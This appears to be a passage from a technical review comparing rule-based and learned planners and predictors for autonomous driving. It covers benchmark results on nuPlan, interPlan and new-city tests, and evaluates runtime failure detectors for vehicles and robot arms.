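Sun and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failures on unfamiliar roundabouts partly to its high capacity. This suggests that the planning-based predictor, which had only six adjustable weights, did better because it could represent fewer rules. But the two models also differed in built-in structure and input. The planning-based predictor's forecasts followed the road, and its cost function favoured keeping clear of other vehicles. It also depended on privileged input, a reference path that showed which exit the driver would take.

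Each of these ingredients can occur without the others. A planner that drives straight ahead at a constant speed has almost no parameters or useful structure. GoIRL, the modern planning-based predictor, has about 3.6 million parameters and still plans routes over drivable road. PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every object, but its performance fell at least as much on changed routes as that of planners that used cameras.

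Most of the relevant experiments test planners rather than predictors. A planner is given the robot's destination, whereas a predictor has to infer where other people are going, so a rule that drives the robot well may predict other people's movements badly. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) used the intelligent driver model, the standard formula for following the car in front, to control simulated cars in busy scenes recorded by Waymo. The simulated cars were on average 7.4 m from where the real ones had been, compared with 3.7 m when they were controlled by SMART, a network of about a million parameters trained on recordings from the same dataset. The success of rule-based planners is therefore only indirect evidence about planning-based predictors.

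### What a small number of rules guarantees

Learning theory gives a reason to prefer low capacity. Suppose a model can represent a finite set H of rules, each of which is either right or wrong on any example. A forecast could count as right, for instance, if it is within two metres of the vehicle's actual position. If we choose one rule in advance and test it on n random examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error rate on those examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2nε²).

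Training chooses a rule after seeing the examples, so it may choose one that was merely lucky. The probability that at least one of the |H| rules looks better than it is by more than ε is at most |H| · exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee that holds for every rule at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

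Sun and colleagues had 1,948 training examples in their test of new roundabout exits. Take δ = 0.05, and suppose each of the planning model's six weights can have ten different values. There are then 10⁶ rules, and the extra term is

√( (13.8 + 3.0) / 3,896 ) ≈ 0.07

If the model is wrong on 10% of the training examples, its true error rate is at most about 17%, with 95% confidence.

A network with 100,000 weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^1,600,000 settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1.1 million, which makes the extra term about 17. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee gives no information. The network would need about 113 million examples to reduce the term to 0.07. The calculation also assumes independent examples, but driving examples often come from the same few minutes of traffic, so even the small model's guarantee is optimistic.

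A network can do well even when its bound is vacuous, because the bound counts every rule the network could represent, including a vast number that training would never select. The LSTM, for example, was more accurate than the planning model on held-out examples from familiar roads.

A more serious limitation for rare and unfamiliar situations is that the bound's "true error" is the error on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. A model could have a single parameter, the number of the exit that it predicts every vehicle will take at a four-exit roundabout. It could represent only four rules, so its extra term would be 0.03, about half that of the planning model. In Sun and colleagues' first experiment, where every training vehicle took the same exit, this model would fit the data perfectly but be wrong about every vehicle that left by another exit.

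For any fixed rule, a change of distribution can raise the error rate by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the new situations never occurred in training, that distance is 1. The bound then puts no useful limit on the error rate, whether the model has six weights or 100,000.

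The planning model's structure helped at the new exits because vehicles still follow the road there. If a small model's structure is wrong for a situation, no setting of its weights produces the right behaviour. A larger model might learn that behaviour if its training data contained an example of it.

### Lane following on nuPlan

nuPlan is a good place to look for the effect of structure because it gives learned and rule-based planners the same privileged input. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how they built the benchmark from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A detailed map shows the lanes, and a labelling system that can use later frames as well as earlier ones supplies the positions of other road users.

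The table shows the benchmark's first results, on a scale from 0 to 1. In closed loop, colliding, leaving the road or failing to make progress can reduce a scenario's score to zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress, safety margins, speed and comfort.

| Planner | How it plans | Open loop | Others replay recordings | Others react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | straight ahead at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
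| IDM | lane centre plus the intelligent driver model | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster | network that reads an overhead image | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver | network that reads lists of objects and lanes | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The two hand-written planners, IDM and the simple planner, have almost no adjustable parameters, but IDM scores about twice as high in closed loop, so low capacity can't explain the difference. IDM follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, and the simple planner does neither. Some of IDM's advantage comes from the map, which the simple planner ignores.

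IDM also beat both networks in closed loop, although UrbanDriver was far better at matching a human driver's path. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the closed-loop comparison may be unfair, because the reacting cars use a similar version of the intelligent driver model. IDM's lead over UrbanDriver was larger when other cars reacted (0.09) than when they replayed recordings (0.05). Since IDM still led when the cars replayed recordings, the similarity can't account for the whole difference.

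Karnchanachari and colleagues also trained UrbanDriver on data from Las Vegas alone. When tested with traffic that reacted to it, the planner scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. This shows that a learned planner can generalise poorly to new cities. We can't tell from the experiment whether rule-based planners generalise better, because they don't give IDM's score for each city.

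The best-known rule-based planner on nuPlan is PDM-Closed, the core of the entry that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It assumes that every other road user will keep its current speed. It generates 15 plans for following the lane, with different target speeds and positions across the lane, scores each for safety, progress and comfort, and drives the best one. On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, it scores about 92 out of 100.

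This high score is weaker evidence of good driving than it seems. Look points out that PDM-Closed chooses among its 15 options with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's own score. This resemblance helps PDM-Closed, but it probably isn't the main reason for the high score. Look's best textbook planner on nuPlan also follows the mapped route, but it uses its own cost function and still comes within three points of PDM-Closed on Val14.

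The scenarios are easier than the score suggests. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a planner can nearly solve Val14 by following its lane and checking for collisions. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) searched Val14 for difficult cases and found 51 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Simulation faults, such as a starting position off the road, caused 20 of these low scores. Unrealistic behaviour by the simulated traffic caused another eight, and basic errors such as getting stuck at a stop line caused 13. None of the 51 scenarios required the car to negotiate a lane change.

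On nuPlan, then, the built-in rule is nearly always the right one. Hand-written rules also improve Diffusion Planner, a network trained by imitation. With reacting traffic, a refinement step that adds such rules raises its score from 82.8 to 92.9 on Val14 and from 69.2 to 82.0 on Test14-hard, a set of more difficult scenarios. The refinement doesn't change the learned network's capacity, so the gain comes from the structure that the rules add.

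In the results Look collects, planners that combine learning with rules score highest in all four tests (Val14 and Test14-hard, each with replayed and with reacting traffic). PDM-Closed scores only 65.1 and 75.2 on Test14-hard, but researchers built that set from scenarios that were hard for it, so it was bound to do worse there.

### When staying in the lane is wrong

Hallgarten and colleagues built a test, interPlan, in which following the lane is often wrong. They took nuPlan scenarios and added parked cars, roadworks, accidents and pedestrians who step out at bus stops, or moved the destination so that the car had to change lanes. The test has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types. The planners they tested had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving.

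The table separates the 30 lane-change scenarios from the 50 others. Those two columns are averages of the published scores for each type.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | Lane changes | Other scenarios | Reached the goal lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 42 | 62 | 30 | 0% |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 31 | 61 | 13 | 0% |
| IDM with lane changes | rules | 75 | 31 | 54 | 17 | 52% |
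| DTPP | learned cost, sampled paths | 73 | 25 | 37 | 18 | 33% |
| PDM-Open | network | 54 | 25 | 28 | 23 | 40% |
| UrbanDriver | network | 50 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 30% |

Rule-based planners took the top three places, but this is weak evidence that they generalise better. IDM and PDM-Closed never reached the goal lane in the lane-change scenarios, and scored 61 and 62 there by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. In the other scenarios, plain IDM did worse than DTPP and PDM-Open, and it scored zero wherever something blocked its lane.

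PDM-Closed still led in those scenarios, mostly because it could edge past a parked car. It scored 74 in the parked-car scenario, compared with 36 for PDM-Open and 10 for DTPP. It is built to try several positions across the lane, which happened to include the right manoeuvre. It had no manoeuvre for an accident that blocked the lane, and it scored zero in that scenario.

Adding a lane-change rule to IDM led to more collisions. In the lane-change scenarios, the modified version reached the goal lane about half the time but avoided collisions only 80% of the time, compared with 100% for IDM and PDM-Closed. Some of the crashes happened because it relied on cars approaching from behind to brake, and they didn't.

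The most useful result on capacity comes from Hallgarten and colleagues, who used Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in two planners. In the first, Llama-7B was fine-tuned on 600 ordinary scenarios and wrote the car's future positions directly. In the second, it received no driving training and only chose a manoeuvre once a second from a short list: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake the obstacle, or stop and wait. PDM-Closed then worked out the path and speed.

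The planner that wrote positions directly scored 16. The combined planner scored 53, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed alone. Adding billions of parameters therefore improved performance on unfamiliar scenes when rules still controlled the movements, but the same language model performed badly without those rules. The combined planner scored 48 with a larger version of Llama and 40 with GPT-3.5, so more capacity didn't help further. But there were only ten scenarios of each type, so a few lucky outcomes could account for differences of that size, and all these language models are now old.

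Distelzweig and colleagues compared rule-based and learned planning on far more scenes. They selected 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings in which the car has to interact closely with others, and another 1,000 at random. They trained their learned planner by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. The scores below are out of 100, with traffic controlled by the intelligent driver model.

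| Planner | Random scenes | Interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 63.7 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.8 | 46.7 |
| SMART (imitation) | 47.7 | 27.7 |
| PDM-Closed with reinforcement learning as a fallback | 65.8 | 48.5 |

PDM-Closed beat the reinforcement-learning planner in random scenes but lost heavily to it in interactive ones, in all eight kinds of traffic that Distelzweig and colleagues tested. A planner scores zero unless it reaches its goal, and PDM-Closed often waited for a gap that never came. The formula for choosing interactive scenes also put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because it gave only half weight to scenes without a lane change or turn.

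The learned planner caused almost no collisions when driving among the copies of itself that it had trained with. In traffic controlled by the intelligent driver model, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training. It seems to have learned how its own copies drive rather than how to cope with other drivers. PDM-Closed can't overfit to other drivers in this way because it learns nothing about them. But it falsely assumes that everyone keeps a constant speed, which makes it too cautious in busy traffic.

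### New cities and imprecise steering

Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, tested the planners in places outside the nuPlan recordings. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 scenarios, many with far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan has. All the planners again received a map and exact positions. The table gives the results when other road users move as they did in the recordings. The column without Sindelfingen is the average over the other four cities, weighted by number of scenarios.

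| Planner | Type | Val14 | New cities | Without Sindelfingen | Distance covered, relative to the human | No at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 83% | 89% |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 62.8 | 50% | 89% |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 49% | 79% |
| PLUTO | imitation with rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 54.5 | 39% | 89% |
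| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 37.7 | 36% | 86% |

PDM-Closed lost nearly half of its score. It was still among the safest planners but drove only half as far as the human driver. CaRL, a network trained by reinforcement learning, collided no more often and drove much farther. If low capacity protected planners in new places, PDM-Closed's score should have fallen less than CaRL's.

Much of the gap between CaRL and PDM-Closed comes from Sindelfingen, which supplies 490 of the scenarios. PDM-Closed scored only 27.2 there, compared with 73.5 for CaRL and 49.2 for Diffusion Planner. Without Sindelfingen, CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed shrinks from about 25 points to 9, and in Munich the two are less than a point apart. CaRL still looks better, but the overall average makes its lead look more consistent across cities than it is.

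The comparison with imitation is also less clear than it appears in the table. When other vehicles reacted, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 50.0 in the new cities, while Diffusion Planner and PlanTF both scored 49.4 and PLUTO scored 63.0. Rules alone therefore gave little or no overall advantage over imitation in that version of the test, though PDM-Closed was still safer than Diffusion Planner, which caused a collision in 28% of scenarios.

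Canevaro and colleagues loosened some of the scoring limits for these cities. For example, a car could stray 3 m beyond the drivable area before it counted as a violation, up from 0.3 m. Under the original limits, the recorded human drivers scored only about 65, because they often crossed lane boundaries to make room for others. The change is reasonable, but it probably favours planners that can leave their lane.

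In a second experiment, Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to the car's acceleration and steering commands. In the harsher version, each error lasted for about half a second instead of changing at every step, which is more like a crosswind or a misaligned wheel. At the highest error level on Val14, with replayed traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell from 92.8 to 70.5, CaRL's from 93.9 to 87.1 and Diffusion Planner's from 89.9 to 52.9. PDM-Closed was less affected by the errors than the imitation-trained planners, perhaps because it keeps steering back towards the centre of the lane. CaRL was the most robust, probably because it had tried random actions and recovered from them during reinforcement learning.

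CaRL has no hand-written lane-following rule. Its designers instead put their knowledge of driving into the reward, so it did not have to learn to drive well from recordings alone. The reward covers progress, safety and comfort, and Canevaro and colleagues note that these match what the benchmark measures. CaRL's result counts against low capacity as the explanation, but it doesn't show that a large network needs no human guidance. Canevaro and colleagues leave open how much of CaRL's advantage comes from its reward, closed-loop practice or the network's flexibility.

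### One end-to-end model with two planners

In all these tests, the planners received a map and nearly perfect positions. Rules might depend on such input more than networks do, because a rule such as "stay 2 m from the parked car" is useless if the planner's input doesn't include the car. Look tested this with the end-to-end planner UniAD. He kept UniAD's perception and forecasts but removed the network that chooses the car's path, trying sixteen textbook planners in its place. These had no detailed map or exact positions and relied on whatever UniAD had detected, including its mistakes.

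Nine of the sixteen drove better than UniAD's own planner in the HUGSIM simulator. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It first uses hybrid A\* to search for a path of short arcs that the car can steer and that keep its whole outline clear of stationary obstacles. An optimiser then adjusts the speed and steering over the next three seconds, comparing the car's position at each moment with UniAD's forecast of where other road users will be.

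The gains depended strongly on what the other cars did. The margins in the table are one standard error.

| Car added to the scene | Gain | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Driving in the same direction | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| None | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
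| Steering at the robot's car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner did so in 13. The textbook planner's rule against driving through a detected object applies to any standing car, however few of them UniAD's planner saw in training. When another car steered at the robot's car, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's. It avoids the places where UniAD forecasts the other car will be, so its rule couldn't help when the forecasts didn't include the turn.

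The results also count against the idea that low capacity alone explains better generalisation. All sixteen planners are hand-written methods with a modest number of settings, but their scores ranged from 26.2 to 41.8, and seven did worse than UniAD's planner. The combination of methods mattered far more than their simplicity. The best system also still used UniAD's large perception network, so it was not low-capacity as a whole.

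One practical benefit of having few parameters is that a planner can be tuned on little data. Look tuned each planner's cost weights and safety margins on only 120 training scenes from nuScenes, then used the same values in HUGSIM. A large network could hardly learn to drive from so few scenes. But a small model can still perform badly if it is tuned on the wrong scenes. Planners that used one of the four methods for choosing speed barely accelerated from HUGSIM's low starting speed and covered little of the route.

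Caution doesn't explain the improvement. The best textbook planner started more slowly than UniAD's, but its gain was smallest (4.0 points) where it was much slower and largest (14.6 points) where the two drove at about the same speed. A flaw in the simulator may have contributed to the gain. HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to get around a stationary car. On nuPlan, which does penalise it, the same planner scored only 81.6 on Val14, well below PDM-Closed.

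Without the map, the textbook planner left the route in turns more often than UniAD's planner did. It had to find the route from UniAD's estimate of where the road was, which often missed the turning the car should take. Rules can therefore work without privileged input, but some work less well.

Look tested only one end-to-end model, and it was not the strongest. The learned model WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, three points above the best textbook planner. UniAD's perception also limited what any planner could achieve. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the textbook planner also hit one in 131 of those. Giving both planners the simulator's true positions would show how many of the shared crashes come from perception.

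### The case for larger models

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, argues for more capacity. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends replacing many small, specialised modules with a few large models, because the modules become too hard to maintain as the system grows and large models can benefit from more data and computation. Waymo wants the data, "rather than brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant.

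PDM-Closed stopped at a blocked lane because its priors were brittle. An engineer can add a rule for overtaking, but then needs more rules for oncoming traffic, drivers who might open a door, and queues that look like rows of parked cars. A large model trained on enough examples could learn these distinctions without anyone listing them. This argument for large models is weaker in situations with few examples, where large models trained in the usual way can rely on shortcuts.

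Waymo has moved towards higher-capacity models while keeping detailed maps and hard constraints. The maps provide additional information, especially in poor visibility. A separate safety system, which also uses AI, enforces the constraints. It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision.

This is a company's account of its own choices, and it doesn't compare small and large models on the same unfamiliar scenes. The 200 million miles reflect the performance of the whole system, so they can't show whether the larger models, the maps or the safety checks are responsible for the results.

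None of the planner experiments varies capacity on its own either. A direct test would start with a planning-based predictor like that of Sun and colleagues and replace its six-weight cost function with networks of increasing size, while keeping the reference path, optimiser and training data the same. If errors on new maps rose with network size, low capacity would be part of the explanation. GoIRL comes closest to such a model, but Pei and colleagues did not measure its errors on new maps or new exits.

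## Can a robot detect that its model is failing and switch?

Engineers can use a planning-based predictor as a backup without knowing exactly why it is steadier. Sun and colleagues tested a hybrid predictor that uses the end-to-end forecast by default and switches to the planning-based one when a detector judges that the end-to-end forecast is probably poor. If x is the scene, h is the recent motion of everyone in it and σ is the detector's output, then

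forecast = f_e2e(x, h) if σ = 0, or f_plan(x, h) if σ = 1

The detector has to recognise trouble in situations it has never trained on. If engineers had recordings of those situations, they could train the predictor on them instead.

### Four ways to decide when to switch

The most common method is to train several networks and check whether they disagree. Sun and colleagues trained five copies of their LSTM from different random starting points. They calculated the variance of the five predicted final positions along each of the two axes, and their system switched if the larger variance passed a threshold.

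Another detector was the discriminator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produced fake histories of vehicle motion, and the discriminator learned to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator classified a new history as fake, the hybrid treated it as unfamiliar and switched. The discriminator received only motion histories because whole scenes are hard to generate.

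Sun and colleagues trained a network to recognise bad forecasts from an LSTM. They labelled a forecast as bad if its average displacement error (ADE) was more than two standard deviations above the mean for the training data. The network takes the scene, the history and the forecast itself as inputs.

The online detector waits 5 or 30 time steps, then compares the other vehicle's actual motion with the forecast. It switches if the forecast gave that motion too low a probability.

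The table shows the results on shifted data. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the detector correctly judged whether the LSTM's error would be high. The error is the hybrid's ADE in metres.

| Method | New exits: accuracy | Error | New maps: accuracy | Error | Altered history: accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | – | 2.965 | – | 1.691 | – | 7.086 |
| Planning alone | – | 0.80 | – | 1.063 | – | 1.043 |
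| Disagreement of five LSTMs | 83.1% | 1.270 | 82.4% | 0.937 | 82.0% | 2.269 |
| GAN discriminator | 84.5% | 0.912 | not given | not given | 87.4% | 1.465 |
| Classifier | 85.0% | 0.680 | 93.0% | 0.742 | 99.2% | 1.059 |
| Observed motion, 5 steps | 89.0% | 0.824 | 85.0% | 0.846 | 94.6% | 1.521 |
| Observed motion, 30 steps | 100% | 0.616 | 100% | 0.644 | 100% | 0.902 |

On the new exits and new maps, the hybrid that used the classifier had a lower error than either the LSTM or planning alone. This was possible because the LSTM was still more accurate for some vehicles. With altered histories, the hybrid was no better than planning alone, because the LSTM was rarely the more accurate predictor.

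A robot could not use the 30-step detector, despite its perfect accuracy, because the forecast also covers 30 steps and has run out by the time the detector produces an output. If each step is a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h has travelled 42 metres by then. The detector's performance still gives a rough idea of how well an ideal switch could do. By that standard, the classifier achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over planning alone on new exits, and about three quarters on new maps.

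Waiting only five steps makes the detector faster but less reliable. The hybrid using this detector did slightly or much worse than planning alone on new exits and with altered histories. Sun and colleagues still recommend online checking as a backup, alongside a faster detector.

A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to its hybrid's prediction error, because accuracy counts every wrong decision equally, whether it adds ten centimetres of error or ten metres. The 5-step detector was more accurate than the classifier on new exits, but its hybrid had a higher error. On familiar maps the 5-step detector was right only 52% of the time, yet its hybrid had 5% less error than the LSTM. The classifier's hybrid stayed within about 2% of the LSTM's error on familiar data in all three experiments, so it kept most of the LSTM's advantage there.

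### Why networks can agree and be wrong

Disagreement measures how far the networks are from one another, not how far they are from the truth. Suppose a car stops 20 metres ahead, and five networks predict final positions of 29.8, 29.9, 30.0, 30.1 and 30.2 metres. The variance is only 0.02 m², but every forecast is about 10 metres wrong. In general,

mean squared error = (average forecast − truth)² + variance of the forecasts

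An ensemble detector measures only the second term. If all the networks have learned the same shortcut, the first term can be very large while the second stays near zero. This may be why the five LSTMs so often made the same wrong forecast. Networks with different designs or training data might disagree more often when they are wrong.

The ensemble also raised false alarms, because its predictions disagreed in some cases where the error was low. Sun and colleagues tried several measures of disagreement and found that the results depended heavily on which one they used.

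The GAN discriminator learned to separate real histories from the generator's fakes, which may not resemble the situations a robot will meet. It also couldn't detect the change in the test of new exits, because a vehicle's recent motion can look normal just before it takes an exit that was missing from the training data.

### Why the classifier worked

The classifier was trained only on familiar data, but the LSTM made enough mistakes on that data for the classifier to learn from. Some of these mistakes had recognisable features, such as a predicted path that left the road or continued past a stop sign. The same features appeared when the LSTM failed at a new exit or on a new map, so the classifier could detect a bad forecast without detecting that the place was new.

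The robot has no such warning when a wrong forecast looks reasonable. If the LSTM predicts that a car will continue along its lane at a steady speed, and the driver brakes to let someone out of a driveway, the forecast looks fine until the car slows. These errors may be more dangerous to a robot than a predicted path through a building, which a simple map check would catch.

The method also needs a predictor that makes mistakes on its training data. A large network that fits almost every training example makes few mistakes to learn from, so engineers would have to collect its mistakes on recordings it wasn't trained on.

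### When most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare enough. Suppose 0.03% of driving cases are dangerous rare events, the upper limit that Waymo's researchers gave for the scenarios in the WOD-E2E benchmark. A detector catches 99% of these events and gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary cases. Out of a million cases:

- 300 are rare events, and the detector catches 297 of them.
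- 999,700 are ordinary, and the detector gives a false alarm in 9,997 of them.

Only 297 of the 10,294 alarms are right, or about 3%. If p is the frequency of rare events, s the share that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

If each case is a five-second stretch of driving, the car has about seven false alarms an hour and one correct alarm every 4.7 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03% for half of the alarms to be correct. Catching 100% of the rare events instead of 99% would barely change the share of alarms that are correct.

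The harm from a false alarm depends on how the robot responds. Switching to another forecast needlessly does little harm. In the experiment with altered histories, the planning model's error on familiar data was about 0.5 m higher than the LSTM's, so needless switches in 1% of cases would add about 5 millimetres to the average error. Correct switches would reduce the average error by only about 2 millimetres, even if each cut an error from 7 m to 1 m, because they are so rare. The hybrid would therefore have a slightly higher average error than the LSTM alone, but it could still be much safer, since the few cases it corrects may be the ones that lead to collisions.

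Stopping is much more disruptive. Seven needless emergency stops an hour would make a taxi service unusable. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, lists discomfort and rear-end collisions as risks of braking too readily. It also warns that safety filters can leave a car stuck and can hide weaknesses in the planner that engineers should fix.

Suppose a robot car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, and stops in 12 metres. A driver following at the same speed who reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 30 metres, so they will hit the robot car unless they were at least 18 metres behind it. A robot car that slows gently when an alarm is doubtful and brakes hard only when a collision looks likely would avoid most of this risk.

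### Watching the errors of a driving predictor

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for evidence to accumulate. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats detection as a trade-off between waiting too long and raising too many false alarms. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), Guo and Su developed a detector of this kind called DC-MMD. They warn that a predictor often fails while its forecasts still look plausible and the uncertainty it reports doesn't rise.

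DC-MMD monitors the predictor's recent errors, which the robot can measure once it sees where other vehicles went. Errors also rise and fall in ordinary traffic. They may be low on a clear stretch of road and high at a busy junction, so a single threshold would confuse a difficult junction with an unfamiliar situation. DC-MMD therefore looks at pairs of consecutive errors, which show how often the error moves between low and high as well as how large it is. For each block of 50 steps, it calculates a distance D between the pattern of recent pairs and the pattern on familiar data. It then updates a running total:

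W_new = max(0, W_old + D − ζ)

The constant ζ is about the average distance for familiar data, so W normally stays low. The alarm goes off when W passes a threshold. With Guo and Su's value of ζ = 0.05, a block with D = 0.15 adds 0.1 to W. If the threshold were 0.25, three such blocks in a row would trigger the alarm, but one would not.

Shifting recorded vehicle positions by up to a metre created unfamiliar scenes and raised the predictors' errors by about 150%. The table shows each detector's false-alarm rate when it is set to catch 95% of these shifts.

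| Detector | Highway | Mixed city traffic | Dense, unstructured city traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each moment separately (best of two) | 57% | 65% | 73% |
| Mode-CUSUM, an earlier running total | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| DC-MMD | 24% | 31% | 39% |

Accumulating evidence helps, but these false-alarm rates are still far too high for rare events. If the 24% rate applied to the driving example above, only about one alarm in 840 would be correct.

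DC-MMD's reported delay is about 17 time steps, compared with 27 for Mode-CUSUM. The delay on a real robot would probably be longer, because a forecast's error isn't known until the predicted period is over. The same problem makes the 30-step detector impractical. The published algorithm makes a decision only once every 50 steps, which is hard to reconcile with an average delay of 17. The difference may be explained by a sliding window, which the paper mentions when discussing how much computation the method needs.

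### Thresholds with a guarantee

Engineers often set the alarm thresholds of detectors for robot arms by conformal prediction, which uses past runs to limit the false-alarm rate. Suppose they record 19 successful runs, note the highest alarm score in each, and set the threshold at the 18th lowest of these scores. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the ranking. Only two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

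The method needs no examples of failure, which is a great advantage when failures could break the robot or hurt someone. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never gave an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that conditions haven't changed, though engineers need the detector mainly when conditions do change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which sets thresholds this way for two-armed robots, notes that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold once hardware wears, sensors drift or the surroundings change.

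*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful runs and tested on real robot arms. Its most consistent version uses a network that converts familiar observations into random numbers close to zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce numbers further from zero, which raises the alarm score. The alarm threshold changes during the task because some stages normally have higher scores than others.

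FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robot arms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing would score 50%. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a user could expect, because they average the best score from several versions of the detector in each test, and a user wouldn't know in advance which version would be best.

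The real arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In the unfamiliar tests, the towel either started crumpled next to a spatula the robot had never seen or was a new colour. Most versions of the detector did worse in these tests when their thresholds came from ordinary runs, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds from successful runs in the new setting worked better, but engineers can't collect such runs for a situation they haven't foreseen. Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable, since many successful runs were slow or jerky.

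### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

A robot arm trained only on white towels may still fold a green one well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector designed to avoid stopping a robot needlessly in such cases. It raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are uncertain.

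To measure familiarity, FIPER trains one network to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate on observations like those in training and less accurate on others. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many actions and calculates their entropy, which is low when they form a few tight groups. An arm that could go around a cup on the left or the right has two good options far apart, so the variance of its planned positions would be high, as in the ensemble of LSTMs, but the entropy would be fairly low.

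They tested FIPER on five tasks, three simulated and two real, using 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one to set it up. The results depend strongly on how the signals are combined and how the threshold is set:

| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| both signals are high | separate quantile at each time step | 91% | 65% |
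| both signals are high | conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| both signals are high | conformal constant | 59% | 87% |
| either signal is high | separate quantile at each time step | 100% | 5% |
| either signal is high | conformal band | 98% | 18% |
| either signal is high | conformal constant | 93% | 43% |

The version that caught 91% of failures also interrupted 35% of successful runs. If an arm fails in one run out of ten, about 22% of that version's alarms would be correct. That share is much higher than in the driving example, mainly because failures are much more common.

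The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to this version, because it sets the threshold separately at each time step and so doesn't control the chance of an alarm over the whole run. It does apply to the conformal band with both signals. The settings in that test should have limited false alarms to 5.5% on average, but the actual rate was 16%. The guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions, and many test runs had changed objects or starting positions. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs for training and setting thresholds. Strictly speaking, this breaks another condition of the guarantee.

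Detectors can also learn from failures. *SAFE* (2025) reads the internal state of a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements, and predicts whether the current attempt will fail. It trains on successes and failures from several tasks and can then monitor new tasks. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) extends it with runs that have added clutter, changed objects or reworded instructions, and uses these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

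Each score below is an F1 score averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are right and the share of failures caught. π0 and π0-FAST are two versions of the arm-control model.

| Detector | π0, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

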